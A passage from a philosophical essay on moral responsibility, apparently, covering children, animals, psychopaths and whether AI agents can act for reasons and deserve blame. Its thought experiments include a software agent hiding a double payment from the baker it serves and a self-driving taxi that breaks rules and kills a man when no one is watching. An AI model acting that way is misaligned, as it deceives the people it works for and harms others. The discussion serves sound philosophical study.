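- It has never had the evaluative capacity. Someone who has lost it might still be acting on values they once judged to be good.
- Considerations guide its choices and do not merely set off its behaviour.
- Some of these considerations matter morally, such as another creature's pain, and it responds to them for the other's sake and not just to relieve its own discomfort.
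- It deserves praise or blame for what it does, and people are not just fond of it, afraid of it or trying to train it.

### Young children

*Moral Agency* (Nailer, 2022), a thesis that builds on Arpaly's work, distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. Basic moral agents can have desires about what others think and feel, so they can want someone to stop being sad. Flexible moral agents can also use moral reasons to guide what they do, which allows them to justify their actions and try to become better people. To do this, they need beliefs about whether actions are desirable, and they must be able to think about their own reasons, an ability that very young children lack.

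Nailer tentatively concludes that children become basic moral agents at about eighteen months, around when they start to pretend and to recognise themselves in mirrors. They become flexible moral agents no earlier than about three and a half, when they can keep track of what others believe and hold back their own impulses. If so, for about two years a child can care about others without being able to judge her reasons.

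Suppose a two-year-old gives her teddy to a crying boy because she wants him to stop being sad. The kindness seems to be hers, but it would be silly to ask her to justify it, or to resent her if she had kept the teddy. This looks like a case of attributability without answerability or accountability. It fits Nailer's account, in which basic moral agents can deserve praise and blame only in the form of a favourable or unfavourable attitude towards them, not punishment.

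The example is not conclusive. The ages are inferred from indirect signs, psychologists dispute them, and children vary. Adults' reactions to small children are also unreliable evidence. Strawson described the way parents treat children as a constantly shifting compromise between managing them and treating them as responsible. Delon (2024) points out in *Letting Animals Off the Hook* that adults evaluate children's motives partly to turn them into people who can be held responsible. For example, a parent who says "that was kind" may be teaching the child what kindness is.

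This problem is less acute with older children, but a ten-year-old can normally ask whether a reason is any good. The philosopher Mark Rowlands cites the two ten-year-olds who murdered James Bulger in England in 1993. He thinks their motives were plainly evil, although they were too young to be morally responsible. Even if he is wrong and the boys were responsible, their case would not show that an agent without the capacity to judge its reasons could be.

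### Animals

Animals avoid one of the difficulties with children, since nobody praises an animal to prepare it for adult life. Delon mentions a dog in Chile that wove through highway traffic to drag an injured dog to safety, and Grace, an elephant that tried to help the dying matriarch of another family and became distressed when she couldn't. Rowlands argues that such animals act for moral reasons through their emotions. Grace's distress was appropriate only if the matriarch's suffering was bad, whether or not Grace could think "this is bad". He calls animals like her moral subjects. They have moral motives, but they aren't responsible, because they understand too little of what they are doing and can't evaluate it.

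Delon doubts that anyone who finds Arpaly's theory plausible can grant that Grace has moral motives but deny that she is responsible. If responding to what matters morally is enough to deserve praise, and Grace does respond to it, then she deserves praise and is responsible. If she isn't responsible, then either the theory's standard for responsibility is too low or Grace's motives are less moral than Rowlands supposes.

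Arpaly herself doubts that animals have moral motives. She allows that a dog may act for reasons to some extent, but thinks it only comes close to responding to moral reasons, because it cannot grasp things like respect for persons, or even friendship. This is plausible for promises and rights, but less so for suffering, which matters morally on almost any view and which an elephant might notice and want to end without any concept of a person. Jennifer Lynn Burgis and Asia Ferrin argue that some animals can show good will in Arpaly's sense, and Ferrin thinks that empathy is enough for it.

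We can't easily tell from the behavior of the dog in Chile whether it wanted to save its companion or only to end its own distress. The primatologist Frans de Waal distinguishes catching another's feelings, being concerned about them, and seeing things from the other's point of view. Many animals, including rodents, catch each other's feelings, and many primates also console each other. An animal that only catches another's distress may be trying to relieve its own. Grace's attempts to help a stranger suggest something more, but a few striking stories are weak evidence of animals' motives.

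People are also much more willing to praise animals than to blame them. If Grace's kindness reflects well on her, the cruelty of orcas that torment baby seals should reflect badly on them. Some philosophers defend the difference by arguing that blame, unlike praise, requires the ability to do otherwise. Others think that animals may be accountable to one another. Dorna Behdadi argues that dogs and their relatives do something like holding one another accountable in play, where they signal what they expect and acknowledge when they have gone too far. But Delon notes that animals might follow social rules that aren't moral rules.

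Delon suggests that some animals' actions may be attributable to them, so that a dog can be courageous or foolish, but that people should not hold these animals accountable. Watson would deny even that the actions are attributable to the animals, since he thinks this sort of appraisal makes sense only for agents that can adopt their own ends.

### Where the requirement still holds

If the two-year-old or Grace deserves any credit, an action can be attributable to an agent that has never been able to judge its reasons. Watson and Korsgaard would have to say that people who admire Grace are mistaken, or that they admire her only as they might admire a good-natured horse. That view is possible, but it depends on the claim that an action is an agent's own only if it comes from what the agent values. The cases of Huck and the woman who still cares for her ex-boyfriend already make that claim doubtful.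 It may be enough that the action comes from something the agent cares about.

Answerability, by contrast, requires being able to defend or disavow what one did when asked why, which neither the child nor the elephant can do. Arpaly's theory is compatible with this because it concerns how much credit or discredit people deserve, and they can deserve either without having to explain themselves to anyone.

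The theory is most open to objection on accountability. Arpaly can say that an agent deserves blame whenever it acts out of ill will, but everyone in these examples whom others could fairly resent, including Randy, can see what others can reasonably expect of them. To show that accountability requires only the right or wrong desires, someone would have to explain why it is fair to resent an orca even though it lacks this ability.

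## What do psychopaths show about the capacity required?

The psychologist Robert Hare describes a man who wanted to buy beer on the way to a party but had left his wallet at home. He didn't feel like walking back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood, robbed the nearest petrol station and badly injured the attendant. Wonderly uses the story in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* to illustrate psychopathy, a personality disorder that combines antisocial behaviour with shallow emotions and a lack of empathy and guilt.

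Unlike an orca or a two-year-old, the robber could presumably judge some reasons. He saw the party as a reason to get beer and the long walk as a reason not to go home. But he seems not to have seen the attendant's pain as a reason to leave him alone. Philosophers therefore use psychopaths to test whether accountability requires only a general capacity to judge reasons or also the ability to recognise moral ones.

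In debates about moral responsibility, philosophers usually imagine a psychopath who is rational in general but cannot see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. Real psychopaths vary more. Clinicians score people from 0 to 2 on each of twenty traits, such as callousness and impulsivity, and usually diagnose psychopathy at 30 points out of 40. The average person scores about 4, and fewer than one in a hundred reaches 30. Ramirez reports in *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility* that between 15 and 38 per cent of male prisoners score at least 25, but some people with the same personality traits stay out of prison and do well in business or politics.

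Some philosophers doubt that psychopaths are good at judging even non-moral reasons. In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2013) describes a prisoner who planned careers in cooking, surgery, flying and architecture, though he had no qualifications for any of them. Jeanette Kennett argues that psychopaths are poor at evaluating their desires and delaying gratification. If so, excusing them would not show that responsibility requires moral evaluation, because they might also lack the general capacity to judge reasons. Paul Litton goes further, arguing that anyone who can govern themselves rationally can also understand moral considerations. In that case, the psychopath philosophers imagine, who is rational but blind to moral reasons, could not exist. The successful psychopaths Ramirez describes are some evidence against Litton, but only if they really are blind to moral reasons.

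### Moral and conventional rules

Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Psychologists call the first kind of rule conventional and the second kind moral. In 1995 Robert Blair tested whether psychopaths draw the same distinction. His participants, according to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, were psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder. He concluded that psychopaths were significantly more likely than others to fail to draw the distinction.

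Blair's psychopaths tended to say that breaking any rule was wrong, whatever an authority said. Moral blindness should lead to a different mistake, because someone who saw nothing special about hurting people should say that hitting is fine if the teacher allows it. Blair suggested that the psychopaths wanted to seem reformed so that they would be released sooner. But Levy points out that one could also conclude that they regard all rules as moral. The sample was also small.

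In a 1997 experiment, Blair and his colleagues measured how much people's skin conductance changed when they saw pictures. Psychopathic men reacted less than other men to crying faces, but just as much to threatening pictures, such as a snake or an angry face. This fits Blair's view that psychopaths lack empathy, but they may still be able to judge someone's distress to be a reason, since people can make that judgement without feeling much.

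In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) asked 109 prisoners to sort a list of acts by whether they were wrong regardless of the rules. To remove the incentive to condemn everything, they told the prisoners that exactly half of the acts were. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

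Levy objects that the new version changed the question. The prisoners had to say what most people would consider wrong, which an anthropologist can do in a society whose morality she rejects. They also knew that the answers were split half and half, which made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, as one would expect if they were working out how other people use moral language. Their overall psychopathy scores made no difference, but prisoners who scored higher on the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse. The experiment is good evidence that many psychopaths can learn what other people regard as moral wrongs, but it doesn't show whether they agree.

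### Later evidence

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. In some studies, participants said whether they would sacrifice one person to save several. In others, they ranked the reasons for and against an action, such as stealing a drug to save one's wife. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in the first kind of task and at 0.10 with less developed reasoning in the second, so it accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in either.

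These small differences count against the popular view that psychopaths cannot follow moral thinking at all. But someone can choose to save the larger number either because lives matter to him or because killing doesn't bother him, and he can rank reasons well without being moved by any of them. Questionnaires about which concerns people find morally relevant are more informative here. In some studies, people high in psychopathy cared less than others about harm and fairness but about as much about loyalty, authority and purity. In another study, they cared less about all five.

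Psychopaths may have particular difficulty with fear. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, members of the general public who scored high on psychopathy judged physical harm much as others did, but considered frightening threats morally neutral. A rapist with a high psychopathy score said of his victims, "They are frightened, right? But, you see, I don't really understand it." He added that he had been scared himself and hadn't found it unpleasant.

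Researchers have also tried to separate what people think from what they know they should say. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment that asked some American online workers whether they found various actions acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested people high in psychopathy differ from other people both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

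Another approach is to measure reactions too fast to fake. In *Implicit moral evaluations*, Cameron, Payne and colleagues (2016) showed people two words in quick succession and asked whether the second named something morally wrong. If "murder" came first, people were more likely to mistakenly call a harmless word like "baking" wrong. Among 235 people outside prison, those who reported more psychopathic traits showed less of this effect, though the correlation was only -0.20. There was no such difference for words that were unpleasant but not immoral.

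Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, reports that he and his colleagues gave similar tasks to prisoners. Words for moral wrongs had little or no effect on those high in psychopathy, although other unpleasant words affected them normally. He concludes that psychopaths can recite moral rules but do not appreciate them. He gives neither the number of prisoners nor the size of the effect, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence is. The evidence also concerns automatic reactions rather than judgements. People can have automatic reactions they reject on reflection, so they might sincerely judge something wrong without having the usual automatic reaction.

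Brain studies have not settled the matter. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015), in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, scanned 88 male prisoners while they watched people harm or help each other. When the task did not require a moral evaluation, prisoners high in psychopathy showed less activity in two brain regions while watching harm than while watching help. But Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, points out that different studies have linked psychopathy to different regions. One review of 25 imaging studies found no reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, while an earlier review that included 16 of the same publications found a reduction.

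Sackris suspects that researchers have looked for a disorder that doesn't exist. He argues that people judge moral questions with the same general capacity they use for other questions, so a disorder could hardly disable moral judgement alone. This doesn't quite follow. A colour-blind man has no defect in his general capacity to judge, but he can't judge some colours by looking, because his eyes don't give him the necessary information. A lack of empathy might similarly deprive someone of what he needs to see why another person's pain matters. The present evidence suggests that psychopaths often understand this less well than other people do, but not that they all lack this understanding completely.

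### The case for exempting psychopaths

Suppose, though, that a robber cannot see others' interests as reasons at all. Watson thinks the robber's cruelty is attributable to him, because he can reflect on what he does and endorse the pain he causes, but does not think he is accountable for it. To resent someone is to begin to address a moral demand to him, which makes sense only if he could understand it. If the attendant he robs says, "You had no right to do that to me," the robber will hear at most a threat. He might have a reason to comply if the police were near, but he would not see the demand itself as a reason.

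Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Wallace thinks accountable people must be able to grasp moral reasons and act on them, so he would exempt someone who cannot. Shoemaker thinks an accountable person must be able to imagine what he has put his victim through, and to care about it, when the victim confronts him. So he too holds that psychopaths' actions can be attributable to them even though they are not accountable, and he adds that they are sometimes answerable because they can cite their reasons. Sinnott-Armstrong would count psychopaths as legally insane if they do not appreciate that serious crimes are wrong. He would keep them in secure institutions that try to manage and treat them, because releasing them would be dangerous.

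Levy argues that even if psychopaths know what morality requires, their actions do not express the sort of ill will that deserves full blame. He imagines a psychopath in a slave society who breaks its rules by refusing to help hunt down an escaped slave. The psychopath deserves no condemnation, since the rule gave him no genuine moral reason to help. When he breaks a genuine moral rule, he sees it in the same way, as a rule that other people accept but that he has no reason to follow.

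The comparison works better for rules than for injuries. The robber ignored a rule against violence, but he also knew he was hurting a man, and his victim can blame him for that without appealing to a rule. Levy replies that the robber did not understand the pain as a moral reason, so he could not disregard it as one.

Levy's second argument concerns the ability to imagine oneself in the past and future. He thinks people need this ability to have long-term plans, and probably to understand what it means to interrupt someone else's. One psychopath said that the man he murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life", as if the victim were still alive. Levy argues that if psychopaths do not understand that others have lives to lead, they cannot intend the special harm of taking a life away. But a swindler who plans his own future badly may still be good at exploiting other people's hopes for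 theirs. Levy restricts the argument to psychopaths who plan badly, and allows that blame should vary with how much each person understands.

In a 2015 paper, Dana Nelkin denies that psychopaths are responsible even in the attributability sense. She imagines one who enjoys watching other people have a good time, much as he enjoys beer and car chases. He may like to cause their pleasure, but he never acts for their sake, so she would not call him kind. By the same reasoning, she would not call a psychopath cruel just because he enjoys causing pain. She admits she is unsure what cruelty's equivalent of acting for someone's sake would be. There may not be one, because cruelty may require only that someone knowingly enjoys the suffering he causes.

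### Talbert's reply

Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, holds that psychopaths can deserve full blame, including resentment. Applied to the robber, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The robber knew that hitting the attendant would hurt him.
2. He can judge what counts as a reason and act on those judgements.
3. By going ahead, he therefore expressed the judgement that the attendant's pain was no reason to hold back.
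4. That judgement shows contempt for the attendant, whether or not the robber has any moral concepts.
5. So the attendant can fittingly resent him.

Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion about people who place no value on others' lives. On this view, a person's capacity to understand morality matters less than the attitude toward other people that his action reflects.

Talbert also replies to Nelkin's example of the pleasure-loving psychopath. If the man likes good music and good company and loves to share them, he may not be kind in the full sense, but he is attracted to something that people ought to find attractive, so something like gratitude seems appropriate. People often thank a stranger who says "It was my pleasure", even if they believe him. Talbert argues that something like resentment is likewise appropriate towards a psychopath who sees no reason to avoid hurting people.

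### Judging that something is no reason

The third step of the argument is the most doubtful, because failing to treat something as a reason differs from judging that it is not one. A woman choosing a sandwich does not treat the number of pigeons on the roof as a reason to have cheese. She has not judged the pigeons irrelevant, because she has never thought about them.

Watson illustrates the problem with a simple creature called Psychlops. It can judge that something's flavour is a reason to eat it, but only things connected with food matter to it. If it ate a person, it could not have asked whether the person's death was important, though one could say that it had treated the death as unimportant. Watson thinks it is too simple to be malicious. Nelkin says that such a creature lacks respect for people but does not disrespect them, and she doubts that psychopaths can show any more ill will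 than it can.

Talbert replies that psychopaths are far more like ordinary people than Psychlops is. They weigh many kinds of reasons and live among others as colleagues and relatives. They can also oppose someone's interests just because they are that person's. This last ability is good evidence of ill will, but psychopaths exercise it in only some cases. Wonderly notes that real psychopaths are not especially sadistic, and the robber wanted beer, not to see the attendant suffer. The ability to judge many kinds of reasons is not enough either. If Psychlops learned to judge investments and chess moves as well as food, it would still have no opinion about whether people's deaths matter.

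A better reason to attribute a judgement to the robber is that he can consider the attendant's pain when deciding what to do. He may realise that the pain will make the man scream, which is a reason to leave quickly. If a friend had warned him, "You'll hurt him," he could have answered, "So what?" That sounds like a judgement that the pain is no reason to stop, and he could have been disposed to make it even if nobody had warned him.

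What the robber means by "So what?" depends on what he understood. The friend meant that the attendant's pain matters in itself. If the robber could only understand this as a warning about trouble for himself, then he means that the pain will not get in his way, which may well be true. In that case he has not rejected the friend's point, because he has not grasped it. The test that distinguished being guided by a reason from judging it applies here too. The robber might spare the attendant if he learned that the man was an old friend who lends him money, but only because the facts about his own interests would have changed. He could not reconsider how much the same pain in the same man should count.

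Talbert could answer that people can feel contempt they are unable to give up, as a lifelong racist may for his neighbours. But the racist presumably knows what it would be for someone's interests to matter in themselves, since he thinks his own family's do, and he denies his neighbours that status. It is less clear that someone who has never seen anybody else's interests in this way can deny that status to anyone.

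### The wrongdoer who doesn't think

Talbert has another argument, which does not depend on what psychopaths judge. Suppose a second robber does the same thing for the same reason. She is capable of seeing why it is wrong, but the thought never occurs to her. Like the psychopath, she has not knowingly rejected the attendant's claim to better treatment. If only a knowing rejection deserves resentment, she does not deserve it either, and nor do many ordinary wrongdoers. Nelkin says that wrongdoers are blameworthy because of a kind of indifference that the psychopath cannot have, but the second robber has only the capacity for it. Talbert asks how a capacity that she did not use could make her action more contemptuous than the psychopath's.

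This is a serious problem for Nelkin's explanation, but an unused capacity could matter in another way. People can reasonably expect the second robber to think about the attendant because she is able to, just as Al could expect Randy to remember the bourbon. Her capacity makes the demand fair, even if it does not change what her action expressed. This reply relies on Wallace's argument about fairness, so it works only if blaming someone involves demanding something of them.

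Talbert doubts that resentment requires a wrongdoer who can understand moral demands. He suggests that resenting someone may simply mean thinking that they intentionally, and without justification, treated you in a way you did not deserve. That thought can be true of a psychopath, but it might also be true of Psychlops, so Talbert still needs to explain why general rationality makes the difference. He adds that if resentment does have this requirement, there is probably a very similar emotion that does not.

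Ramirez defends something close to this compromise. He thinks that psychopaths are not morally responsible but that others can fittingly hate them or hold them in contempt for the values their choices express. If that is right, both sides can agree that the attendant may despise the robber for what he did. They still disagree about whether it makes sense to expect an apology from him, or to punish him because he deserves it.

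### Agents that evaluate but not morally

The same question arises for any agent that can judge reasons but cannot recognise moral ones. If such an agent doesn't count someone's suffering as a reason, what that failure expresses depends on how far the agent can consider the suffering.

| The agent and another's suffering | What its failure to count the suffering expresses | Is it accountable? |
|---|---|---|
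| It does not notice the suffering and could not | No judgement | No |
| It foresees the suffering, but can only ask how it affects the agent's own aims | A judgement that the suffering does not affect those aims | Yes for Talbert, no for Watson and Nelkin |
| It could see that the suffering matters in itself, but does not think about it | Perhaps no judgement, but a failure to use a capacity | Yes, if others could fairly expect it to think |
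| It understands the claim that the suffering matters in itself, and rejects it | A judgement that the suffering is no reason | Yes, though some would excuse an agent that could not have known better |

The agent in the second row can have the evaluative capacity, though it judges its reasons only by its own aims. On Talbert's view, that is enough to make it accountable whenever it knowingly harms someone for a bad reason. Watson's and Wallace's views imply that even much better judgment of this kind would bring it no closer to being accountable.

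In practice, this agent may be hard to distinguish from the one in the last row, because both may do the same harm and shrug when someone objects. Asking them whether the harm was wrong may not help either. The prisoners could have sorted the list of wrongs by knowing what other people think, and the agent in the second row could learn that too.

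## Could a machine take something as a reason at all?

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold. The cold causes this and is also a good reason to heat the room, but nobody supposes that the thermostat takes it as a reason. The software agent that hid the double payment from the baker is harder to classify. Before asking whether such a system could judge its reasons, we need to know whether it could take anything as a reason, even in the minimal sense in which the child with the broken cup seems to.

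Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons*, asks whether robots can have motivating reasons, or whether there are only explanatory reasons for what they do. He calls a robot's programming the structuring cause of its behaviour. The triggering cause is what happens around the robot at the time.

These two causes do not rule out a motivating reason, though a sceptic might think they leave nothing for one to explain. Nora's upbringing and her discovery of the double payment could also explain her silence, and she would still have had a reason for it. Whether behaviour has a motivating reason depends on how its causes produce it.

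### From thermostats to agents

The baker's distress would be the agent's reason for staying silent only if the agent chose silence because it predicted that distress, and had some goal that upsetting him would frustrate. A thermostat has an internal state that varies with the temperature, but it doesn't compare options, and it will keep heating a house even when every window is open.

Some philosophers, including Kadri Vihvelin, hold that the human ability to choose for reasons differs from a thermostat's capacities in complexity but not in kind. Kasirzadeh and McGeer reject this view in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, following Gilbert Ryle. A vase is fragile without doing anything to become so, whereas a person learns to play chess by practising and adjusting to the results. They argue that AI systems built on logical rules have only dispositions like the vase's fragility,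 but that systems which learn from rewards can have abilities more like the chess player's.

Fred Dretske also made learning essential to action. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains Dretske's view with a bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty. The bird learns to peck whenever its visual system is in a certain state, partly because that state indicates red pellets, so what the state is about helps to explain what the bird does. In a thermostat, the manufacturer has already connected the internal state to the behavior it causes.

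Butlin objects that learning isn't enough for agency. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct ones. It meets Dretske's conditions but pursues no goal. Its answers have no effect on which picture comes next, so it can't learn to give an answer for the sake of its effect on later pictures. Butlin therefore counts a system as an agent only if it has learned to produce outputs because of what they lead to.

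Systems can learn this through reinforcement learning, in which they receive numerical rewards instead of correct answers. One such system, DQN, learned to play Atari video games with the score as its reward. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will eventually follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it adjusts that estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

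where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that moving left scores nothing but leads to a position from which a shot scores a lot. Once DQN has learned the value of the shot, the formula raises its estimate for moving left as well. It comes to move left because of what this makes possible, and Butlin concludes that it is an agent.

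But DQN moves left only because it has learned that moving left is worth a lot in that position, which is more like a habit. It doesn't predict the shot. Model-based systems also learn where each action leads. They look several steps ahead and choose the action that begins the most rewarding sequence, so the predicted result guides the choice. Psychologists test for the same difference in animals by making a reward less valuable and seeing whether the animal stops working for it.

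In a 2023 paper, Butlin argued that model-based systems act for reasons because they act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals". In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung quotes this and replies that the condition is too weak, because the brain also predicts the results of movements in ways that people can neither experience nor reflect on, and those predictions are not their reasons. He thinks that a system acting for reasons needs beliefs, meaning states that it can combine with one another and with different goals, and revise given new evidence. He also thinks the system must own its reasons. The ability to reflect on them as reasons, and to endorse or reject them, would be enough for ownership, but he leaves open whether something less would also be enough.

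The minimal sense should require less than reflection, since the child with the cup may be unable to reflect on his reasons. Dung's requirement of beliefs deals with the problem about movement without requiring reflection. A prediction that only adjusts someone's grip can't help her decide whether to ring the baker. If the software agent can use its prediction of someone's distress to decide what to write, when to send it and whether to get the refund first, the prediction is available to the agent as a whole, not just to one mechanism inside it.

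Language models are a harder case because much of their training involves predicting the next word of existing texts. Butlin held that a model with only this training is not an agent, for the same reason that AlexNet isn't. But Sripada notes in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that developers now also use reinforcement learning, including to train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Dung observed that a chatbot did nothing until someone prompted it and could only produce text. An agent that pays suppliers and sends monthly summaries can affect the world more directly, so it could satisfy the minimal sense if its predictions guide its choices.

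### Judgement without a rulebook

In 2015 the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser gave two arguments against autonomous weapons that also bear on other machines. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) reconstructs one of them roughly as follows:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that it reduces to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
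3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.

They support the second premise with John McDowell's claim that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. For example, "Report every mistake at once" is a sensible rule for an accounts assistant, but following it would seem wrong if she had to interrupt a funeral to do so.

The first premise is more doubtful. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls its picture of AI outdated, because developers can give a system many examples and a procedure for learning from them without writing down any principles for it to follow. A system that learns to play chess well becomes sensitive to things like material advantage and king safety, which guide its moves, but it doesn't store them as a list of rules.

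Defenders of the argument could answer that a trained network is still a set of instructions that a computer carries out, but the same would be true of a detailed enough computer simulation of a brain. McDowell denied that anyone could state principles that give the right answer in every case, but he did not deny that a mechanism could find the right answer without them. Neither success at chess nor the lack of a complete moral code settles whether a machine could learn to recognise moral considerations.

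Their other argument accepts that machines might make fewer mistakes than people. *Should we stop killer robots* compares a soldier who knows when an attack is justified but hits the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a weapon that hits the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that the weapon would still not be acting for the right reasons, which they think just war theory requires.

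This resembles the complaint about Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices only because it is good for business. But the grocer does act for a reason, and a machine might too. The Gradient describes a hypothetical robot that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, because it knows that other soldiers recently pretended to surrender and then attacked. If the earlier trick guided its choice, the robot acted on a consideration, even if it did so badly.

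Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would deny even this. They think that taking something as a reason means either having something like a belief that it is a reason or holding it before one's mind, and that a machine can do neither. The minimal sense doesn't require the belief. It might require holding a consideration before one's mind, if that only means having it available when choosing. If it means being conscious of the consideration, the argument depends on whether machines can be conscious and whether acting for reasons requires consciousness. Dung regards the second question as open.

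### Sampling and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a more recent argument about language models. He holds that only agents that commit themselves to what they do can be morally responsible. They must be able to regard their actions as their own, and their thoughts must have what he calls intrinsic intentionality, meaning that they are about something for the thinker, not only for an observer. When a woman looks into the yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought is about a dog whether or not anyone interprets it, and she is mistaken if no dog is there. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken.

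Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. At each step, a model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This randomness doesn't make an answer the model's own, though it may look like choice because the same prompt can produce different answers. He thinks models that write out several lines of reasoning and select one don't deliberate either, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an external score rather than by recognising reasons.

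He is right that a random draw is not a choice. But if considerations guide a language model, they do so before the draw, by affecting the probabilities. Suppose the baker's emails show that he likes to hear about problems at once, and this makes the agent much more likely to mention the double payment. The draw adds noise to this effect but doesn't produce it. Developers can also remove the noise by having the model always pick the most probable token, and nobody would think that this alone turned it into an agent or stopped it from being one.

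Keshet also says that models learn only to predict the next token of human texts and that sampling plays no part in their training. This is not true of models that developers train further by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and is adjusted according to how well they score. This training might only teach the model to please whoever gives the scores, but it does make the model's behavior depend on the results of its earlier behavior.

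The claim about intentionality is harder to assess. On Dretske's view, the state in the bird's visual system represents red pellets because the bird has learned to use it as a sign of them, and no observer has to interpret it. If he is right, states that a machine has learned to use could be about things in the same way. Nothing in the thermometer uses its reading, but the baker's agent might use its prediction of his distress to decide what to write. Keshet would answer that the prediction still means nothing to the agent. Philosophers who think meaning depends on how a system uses its states will want to know what the agent lacks.

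His point about commitment is stronger, but it concerns a more demanding ability. He notes that a model may say that people should keep their promises and later defend breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. If so, we could hardly ask the model to answer for what it said. But his mother's sadness can guide the child with the cup even if he has no settled view about hiding things from her.

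### The taxi that doesn't stop

A machine that can be guided by considerations might also deserve blame for which ones guide it. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some present or near-future systems can deserve blame, though only in the attributability sense. This kind of blame involves thinking badly of an agent and disapproving of what it did, but not resentment or punishment.

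One thought experiment compares a human taxi driver with a self-driving taxi. Travis, the driver, cares only about profit. Late one night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is there to see, so he runs the man over. Tesber, the self-driving taxi, also has maximising profit as its main goal, and it has learned that breaking traffic rules can increase profit when nobody is watching. In the same lane, it detects the man, registers that there are no witnesses, infers that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. Travis is ruthless, and Tesber seems just as indifferent to the man's life.

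To show that this is not just a metaphor, they rely on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of good will. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent is blameworthy for what it does if this is explained by an intrinsic desire for something bad, or by the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good.
2. Some AI systems can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
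4. This lack explains why it ran the man over.
5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running him over.

Altehenger and colleagues defend the second premise by going through four theories of what a desire is.

| Theory | What it is to desire something | Could Tesber desire profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | To be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about | Yes, if its representations count as beliefs |
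| Teleofunctionalist | To have a state whose function is to cause such behaviour | Yes, if design or learning can give a state a function |
| Reward theory | To have a learning system that treats it as a reward | Yes, if Tesber learns by reinforcement |
| Phenomenological | To be disposed to feel pleasure at the thought that it has come about | Unknown, because nobody has settled what feelings depend on |

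One objection to the functionalist answer is that real beliefs must help to produce speech, which Tesber's representations do not. The reply is that, by this standard, babies and most animals would also have no beliefs, and so no desires. The objection would apply less to a language-model agent in any case, since what it represents does affect what it writes.

Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold the reward theory. If Louis is learning to dance and his partner's smile reinforces the step he has just taken, then he intrinsically desires that people smile at him. The theory fits Tesber if Tesber is still learning from its profits, but it fits the baker's agent less well if the developers stopped that agent's reinforcement learning before he began to use it. Butlin thinks that a system can remain an agent after its training ends, because the training still explains what it does. But if a desire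 is part of a working reward system, it is less clear that the agent keeps its desires once nothing rewards it.

The fourth premise needs support because the absence of something that would have prevented an event does not always explain the event. If aliens had given every creature eternal life, the crops would not have failed, but nobody would explain a bad harvest by the aliens' absence. A lack of rain does explain it, because it could easily have rained. Altehenger and colleagues say that Tesber, similarly, could easily have had a desire to avoid killing people. Its designers could have built one in, or it could have learned one, and then it would have stopped.

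They use the same idea to answer the objection that their view makes toddlers and rattlesnakes blameworthy too. A toddler or a snake couldn't easily have had a desire to avoid killing people, so its lack of one doesn't explain the harm it does. This makes blame depend on the wrong thing. If an injection could give dogs a concern for human life, vicious dogs would become blameworthy as soon as the injection was easy to get, even if they had never had it. They also give a better reply, which is that it would not be so bad if some animals and small children were blameworthy, as long as this implied nothing about punishment.

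They also consider an objection from Hakli and Mäkelä, who argue that robots can't be responsible because other people have engineered their goals, much as a manipulator might implant goals in a person. Sripada makes a related argument about reinforcement learning. An agent whose only reward is cheese can't knowingly and competently choose grapes over cheese. Nor can it learn to want grapes instead, because the reward is the standard by which it learns. If its designers had given it a bad goal, it would be stuck with that goal, and it seems wrong to hold it responsible. Sripada adds that the same is true of people if their minds work this way.

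Altehenger and colleagues reply that such arguments may show that punishing an agent is unfair, but not that its action fails to reflect on it. Travis is still ruthless even if a terrible childhood or an evil neuroscientist made him so. Watson says much the same about the thief whose upbringing taught him to despise trust. This reply answers Hakli and Mäkelä on attributability, and it doesn't conflict with Sripada, who is asking about a kind of responsibility that includes being fit for punishment.

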